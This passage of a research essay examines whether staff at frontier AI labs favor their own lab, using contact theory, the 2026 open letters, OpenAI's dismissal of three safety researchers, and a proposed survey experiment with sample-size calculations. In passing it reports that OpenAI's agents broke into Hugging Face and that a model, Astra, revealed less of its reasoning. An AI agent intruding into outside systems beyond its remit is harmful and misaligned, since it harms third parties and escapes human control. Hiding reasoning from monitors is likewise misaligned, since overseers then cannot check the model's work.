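However, hiring is one of the main things labs compete over. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered very large pay packages to researchers at OpenAI and other labs. After several OpenAI researchers accepted, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", according to Wired. In another message, Altman contrasted missionaries with mercenaries and predicted that the missionaries would win. Messages like these encourage staff to think of the rival as immoral, one of the conditions that increased bias in Pechar and Kranton's meta-analysis.

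Neither message shows how OpenAI's researchers felt about the colleagues who had left. Executives had to stop further departures, so they had good reason to make leaving sound disloyal. Some staff may have been angry, and others may have wondered whether to seek offers themselves.

Friendships formed in cross-lab work can also lead to recruitment, because labs often find new staff through people who already work there. A researcher who gets along well with engineers from a rival lab during a joint evaluation becomes easier for that lab to hire. Her managers may be glad that the evaluation went well but worried about losing her. This gives companies a reason to prefer the arrangements that create the least contact, such as separate teams, test materials that anyone can download, and exchanges that go through lawyers or a third party.

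On balance, moves between labs probably make a few individuals fairer without doing much for the labs as a whole. A researcher who moves stays friends with only some of her former colleagues, but they all lose her and may resent the company that hired her. How a person leaves seems to matter too. Schulman moved for the sake of the work and praised the employer he was leaving, while Meta's offers looked like a raid to people inside the labs it recruited from. Researchers could test whether friendship or loss has the larger effect by comparing how staff grade a rival's incident report before and after a close teammate joins that rival, and doing the same for staff whose teammate left for a university. Grades for the rival should rise if friendship has the larger effect and fall if loss does.

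### Which conditions each kind of contact meets

The table's entries on Allport's conditions are judgments based on public accounts, because nobody has asked the participants. "Authorities" includes the companies' executives as well as regulators.

| | Joint evaluations | Industry bodies | Conferences and joint papers | Moves between labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who meets whom | A few testers and organizers at two labs | Technical experts, lawyers and executives at member companies | Researchers from most labs, with academics, government testers and non-profits | The person who moves and a whole new team |
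| How often | One published exercise, over several weeks | Since 2023, on no published schedule | A few days a year, or months for some papers | Every working day |
| Terms | Public models only, separate teams, separate reports | Confidential, limited to agreed topics | Work that the labs allow staff to publish | A duty to keep the old employer's secrets |
| Equal status | Yes | Formally | Roughly | Usually |
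| Common goal | In part | Yes, on specific threats | Clear for co-authors, vague for people attending a conference | Yes, but it is the new employer's goal |
| Need to cooperate | Little | Some, when members write guidance together | High for experiments, low for position papers | High |
| Support from authorities | Mixed, since both labs published but Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access | Strong from executives at member companies, doubtful from antitrust officials | Yes, within limits on secrecy | Strong from the new employer, often not from the old one |
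| Chance of friendship | Low | Low for most staff | Good for people who meet over several years | High |
| Main reason the effect may not spread | Very few people take part | Other staff never hear of the help they received | Participants are senior and choose each other | New colleagues may see the newcomer as an exception |

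## Whether staff act as members of a field

A researcher can spend weeks with people from other labs without changing which group she identifies with. Her loyalties are easier to see when her employer and the wider field want different things, as happened several times in 2026. Staff at competing labs twice signed open letters together, and in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom say the company told them it objected to their contact with outside safety groups.

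### Backing a rival against the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow broader US military use of its model Claude. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and staff at those two companies then published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), they wrote in solidarity with Anthropic, a direct competitor, and asked their own leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" by refusing the same terms.

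Signers had to prove they had a Google or OpenAI email address, according to the French news site Clubic, so the totals are probably genuine, though no outsider appears to have audited them. The earliest breakdown comes from The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, and a slightly later one from Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The February 28 figures come from a weaker source, Mr Branding's blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The last total comes from a Korean news report by 김 (2026), *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발*.

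| Count | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reports (The Decoder) | 175 | nearly 50 | about 225 |
| Soon afterwards (Engadget) | almost 400 | the rest | over 450 |
| February 28 (Mr Branding) | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| March 4 (김) | no breakdown | no breakdown | 957 |

The signers argued that the Pentagon was making each company afraid that the other would give in, and that this could work only while neither knew where the other stood. Whether a letter solves that problem depends on what each company wants. If each would refuse the terms as long as it could count on the other to refuse, they only need to learn each other's position, without any loyalty to a larger group. But if each would most like to win the contract while the other refuses, knowing that the other will refuse makes accepting more tempting, and only loyalty or some penalty would keep both refusing.

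김 reports that OpenAI soon signed its own contract with the Pentagon and, after criticism, added a ban on domestic surveillance to its policy. That looks like the second situation, in which one company takes what the other turned down. But The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman had told his staff the contract would include the safety limits Anthropic wanted, and that he hoped to find terms that would suit other AI companies. If he got those limits, OpenAI took the business without abandoning the common position. Clubic reports doubts about how well the limits would hold if surveillance law changed.

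The Trump administration designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the US had mostly used for Chinese companies, and Anthropic sued. In March, more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Filing a brief takes more commitment than adding a name to a web page, where some signers stayed anonymous, and this brief was meant to help a competitor win its case.

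It is less clear that these people were acting as members of an AI safety field. They could have opposed mass surveillance as citizens, or as engineers who did not want their work used in weapons. In 2018, according to Clubic, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. The protesters had no rival lab to side with, so they did not need a cross-lab identity to oppose their employer over military work. Some of the 2026 signers would probably have done the same if Anthropic had not existed.

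### Asking the government for a way to slow down

The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier," was closer to AI safety. It appeared on July 28, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signers warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that no company could easily slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

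A copy of the signatory list on GitHub, made on the day of publication, has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, with a few from smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. Later that day, Andrew Trask recounted the signers and divided each company's total by its headcount on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

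| Company | Signers, evening of July 28 | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn data is self-reported and Trask counted signers by searching the page for each company's name. Google's share is probably too high, because its headcount seems to cover only its AI staff, while the signers include people from other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud.

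The total rose to 1,224 by the next day and 1,324 in early August, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. By the autumn it had reached 1,386. Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, wrote that she was "guesstimating" this to be 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees (quoted by Mowshowitz). Her guess looks high. The three labs in the table already had over 26,000 employees, and 1,386 is 5.3% of that number. The true share is lower still because the 1,386 include people from Meta and elsewhere. Wang would be closer if she meant only research staff, but nobody seems to have published a count of them.

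Most signers did not have to choose between their field and their employer. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had called for a verifiable way to pause AI development. An Anthropic employee could sign out of loyalty to the company as easily as to the field, which may partly explain why Anthropic's share was three times OpenAI's. Another possible reason is that people who worry about AI are more likely to join Anthropic.

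The 62 signers at Meta are better evidence. Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zhao and his colleagues put their names, or at least their employer's name, to a warning that their chief executive was mocking. They sided with people at competing labs against their own company's public position, as members of a wider field would, though they may simply have thought that Zuckerberg was wrong.

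The wording allowed people with different opinions to sign. Mowshowitz admired this, pointing out that someone could support building the tools without thinking it was time to use them. The signers at OpenAI disagreed with one another. Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development", while a colleague who posts as viemccoy wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". A signature is therefore only weak evidence of what the signer thinks of other labs. The letter's argument also fits the view that competition is the problem. The signers asked a government to change the conditions that put a lab at too great a disadvantage if it slowed down alone, and they did not claim to trust each other to slow down.

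Several people on the list had already done joint work or changed labs. Zaremba, Bowman, Perez and Xiao worked on the 2025 joint evaluation, and Schulman, Leike and Coxon moved between labs. This could be because contact with other labs builds a sense of belonging to the field, or because people who already care about the field volunteer for joint projects and sign letters. Comparing the signing rate among all staff who have written papers with rival labs to the rate among similar colleagues who have not would tell us a little more, but it would still not show whether the contact or the concern for the field came first.

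### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had co-written the 2025 paper on keeping models' reasoning readable, which Korbak and Balesni led before joining the company. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Over the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid building models whose reasoning people cannot read. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got OpenAI's authorization to talk about it with Greenblatt, and sent Greenblatt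 a version without company secrets. According to the Associated Press (2026), the researchers' letter calls this "cross-company work".

When OpenAI let the evaluation group METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak says the two communicated on OpenAI's internal chat system and on the messaging app Signal.

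On September 1, The Information claimed that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it stronger but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

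| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | Korbak says OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR. Balesni says it cited "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says it cited her access to an executive's email. | The three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, more than once and in ways that went beyond work with the outside evaluators. |
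| The leak | All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. | OpenAI's investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three described in their letter. |
| Signal | Korbak calls disappearing messages "basic security best practice". | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the sole reason. |
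| The executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. | The access itself was not the problem. |
| Proof | They received no written explanation. | OpenAI keeps individual employment matters private. |
| Safety advocacy | Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. | The decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". |

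Most of the researchers' side comes from their published letter and their posts. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, quotes them. Financial Express prints OpenAI's full October 9 statement. OpenAI's research leaders also wrote that they had championed the three researchers' voices, and that they agreed that keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring needs an industry-wide commitment.

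Neither account is obviously false. A company investigating a leak has a legitimate reason to care about unapproved channels, and OpenAI may have evidence that it is withholding because of employment law or ordinary decency. But it has asked people to accept its conclusion without seeing that evidence. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, it described a "pattern of misconduct" but disclosed no details. The researchers have given more detail, but they have an interest in the outcome and may not know everything OpenAI found. No court, regulator or independent reviewer appears to have published a finding by early December. California sued OpenAI in November over its safety record, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general on the company's "internal culture", but the attorney general's claim is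 an allegation, and ITPro does not connect it with the dismissals.

If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished two people for acting as members of a field that includes outside evaluators. If OpenAI is right, the dismissals reveal little about the company's attitude to the field, though loyalty to outside colleagues may have made the researchers less careful with their employer's information. The effect on other staff could be much the same either way, because they cannot see the evidence and know only that three people with unusually close outside contacts lost their jobs. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. OpenAI responds that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety groups.

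OpenAI's later agreements with outside assessors also limit contact. In November, it signed agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its safety work from inside the company. Apollo's team can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. By comparison, Anthropic told its staff in October to share information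 with METR except in a few categories, such as the internal designs of its models.

Before their dismissal, the three researchers behaved roughly as supporters of dual identity would hope. One commenter quoted by Mowshowitz wrote that they pushed OpenAI to do better from the inside and defended it when they thought outside criticism was unfair. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy that he was allowed to say so. If the commenter's description is accurate, OpenAI lost three of the people best placed to show colleagues that someone could be loyal to both the company and the field.

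### Solidarity alongside favoritism

None of these episodes includes a measure of own-lab favoritism. A researcher at another lab can admire Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon and still grade its incident reports more harshly than her employer's. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that labs' policies let researchers "trash rivals" on X, and those policies also cover people who sign joint letters.

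Anthropic is the clearest example. It had by far the highest share of signers on a July letter that OpenAI also endorsed. Yet Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, described colleagues there who needed OpenAI to be worse. He may have exaggerated, and he may not have had the signers in mind. But if his description is accurate and applies to them, the staff most willing to act alongside a rival were also suspicious of it, and the number of signatures would have been a misleading measure of how fairly they judged it.

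Self-selection is also a problem. About 96% of the staff in Trask's table had not signed on the first day. Some had probably not heard about the letter, some may have disagreed with it, and others may have worried about their careers. Even if every signer judged rival labs fairly, the average employee might not. The dismissals involve only three people, and there is even less reason to think they were typical.

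The letters do show that a common cause can bring hundreds of staff at competing companies to take the same public position within days, which is a precondition for a field-wide safety identity. Curi reports something similar inside one company: after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns about its safety practices. Staff who publicly criticize their employer are at least not blindly loyal to it, but they can think their own lab is moving too fast without having any particular opinion of the others.

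### The missing measurements

No published survey or experiment appears to have measured how strongly staff at frontier labs identify with their employer or with the field, or how much they favor their own lab. The evidence about identity consists of public acts, interviews and a few essays by former staff, all of which overrepresent people willing to speak.

Richter and colleagues measured health care staff's loyalty to both their team and the whole organization, and the same approach would work at labs. The harder problem is getting access to staff. A lab has little to gain from a finding that its safety staff are biased, and a competitor or regulator could use it against the lab. Staff also have reasons to be cautious. Almost a quarter of the first 1,134 signers of the July letter (267) withheld their names, although most of them worked for companies that had endorsed it. After the October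 dismissals, OpenAI's staff might suspect a trap if a survey asked them whether they feel closer to the field than to the company.

### A test that switches the lab's name

The test needs two measures of identity and one of judgment. To measure identity, researchers could use a six-item scale that Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth published in 1992, which is widely used. It asks people how far they agree, for instance, that criticism of their organization feels like a personal insult, or that they usually say "we" when they talk about it. Researchers could ask each item about the person's lab and then about "people who work on AI safety". They need separate scores because someone can identify strongly with both groups, as dual identity requires, and a single question about which group matters more would miss this.

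For the second, staff would grade short incident reports like the two that our researcher read. They would rate how serious the lapse was, how careless the lab had been and how much they trusted its account. Each person would grade three reports, one naming their own lab, one naming a rival and one naming no lab. The researchers would rotate the names at random so that, across all respondents, each report appeared equally often in each of these three versions. If staff graded their own lab more kindly, differences between the reports could not explain it.

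The baseline is the score staff give a report that names no lab. Suppose they rate conduct 5 out of 10 on average in that case, 6.5 when the report names their own lab, and 4.5 when it names a rival. Leniency toward their own lab then accounts for 1.5 points of the 2-point gap, and harshness toward the rival for 0.5. A panel of outside experts could grade the same reports without lab names. If the panel's average was also 5, the staff's main mistake would be overrating their own lab, which warmer feelings toward the rival would not correct.

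Staff know their own lab's real incidents, so an invented report might look false to them. Researchers could truthfully describe the reports as composites of real incidents with names and details changed, without revealing that they were comparing labs. Respondents should answer the identity questions on another day, because a question about loyalty to their lab could make them think of themselves as its members just before they grade it. Researchers should also have them rank the importance of practices such as outside access before they see any lab names, to detect in-group projection.

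Some of the staff would then do joint work, and all of them would take the survey again with new reports. The test needs a comparison group that does no joint work over the same months. Otherwise, if a rival had a serious accident between the two surveys, everyone's opinion of it would fall, and joint work would look harmful even if it had helped. Comparing volunteers with non-volunteers would bring back self-selection, so researchers should ask for volunteers, draw lots among them for the first round, and let the others take part later.

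The result could help to separate the explanations this research has produced, because they predict different combinations of changes.

| View | After joint work, compared with staff who did none |
|---|---|
| One shared identity | Identification with the field rises, and the gap shrinks most among those for whom it rises most |
| Contact | The gap shrinks even among people whose identification with the field does not change |
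| Dual identity | The gap shrinks most among people who identify strongly with both the lab and the field |
| Competition | The gap hardly changes, or returns when the labs next release competing models |
| Shutting out outsiders | The gap between labs shrinks, but grades for an academic group or a small developer fall |

To test the last of these, the researchers would have to give some respondents reports labeled with an outside group's name instead of the rival's. To test the competition view, they would have to repeat the survey soon after a major launch.

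### How many people it would take

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between staff who did joint work and staff who did not. If grades have a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, that is 0.6 points. They would accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. In the standard formula for comparing two equal groups, these correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84. The formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3², or about 174.2, so they need 175 people per group and 350 in all.

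That calculation assumes each person grades a report from their own lab and one from the rival, and that the outcome is the gap between the two grades. It also assumes that people who grade one report generously tend to grade the other generously too, with a correlation of 0.5, in which case gaps vary about as much as single grades do. If each person graded only one report, the study would need four groups of about 349 people each, or almost 1,400 in all. Asking everyone to grade both reports takes fewer people, but respondents are more likely to notice the comparison and correct for it.

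An effect of 0.3 may also be optimistic. The contact research suggests smaller ones.

| Effect the test should detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations | 175 |
| 0.15, Clochard's average for registered studies | about 700 |
| 0.08, Lowe's average for contact alone | about 2,450 |

Adjusting for each person's gap in the first survey would cut the required sample by a quarter, from 175 to about 131 per group, if people's gaps before and after correlate at 0.5. But teammates talk to each other and tend to think alike, so a team of ten gives less information than ten unconnected people. If the lottery assigned whole teams of ten, and even 5% of the variation in the gap lay between teams, the 175 would grow to about 253. People would also change jobs between the surveys, which would further raise the number needed.

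Few labs could supply these numbers. No lab publishes how many of its staff work on safety, but suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, one in 25 works on safety, and half of those answer both surveys. That lab would supply 100 people, so reaching 350 would take four labs of its size. Only 175 of the 350 would have to do joint work, but that is still far more than any exercise so far has involved. If a joint evaluation takes ten people from each of two labs, the researchers would need nine evaluations, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published one. Including engineers and product staff would make the survey larger, but they rarely take part in joint work.

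Pooling several labs also creates difficulties. Staff at a market leader and at a smaller lab may react differently to contact, as majority and minority groups often do, and 350 people would be too few to measure the two effects separately. The labs would probably insist that no single company's results be published. A university team would have to hold the answers, promise never to show employers anything that could identify a person, and refuse to report on small groups. Antitrust lawyers might still question why four competitors were coordinating a study of their employees.

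Finding out first whether the favoritism exists would be much easier. That requires only people who each grade a report from their own lab and one from a rival, with no joint work or comparison group. Under the same assumptions, 88 respondents would be enough to detect a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, and one large lab could probably provide them. If the gap were close to zero, there would be little reason to run the larger study, but if it were 2 points, as in the example above, even a modest change might be worth measuring.
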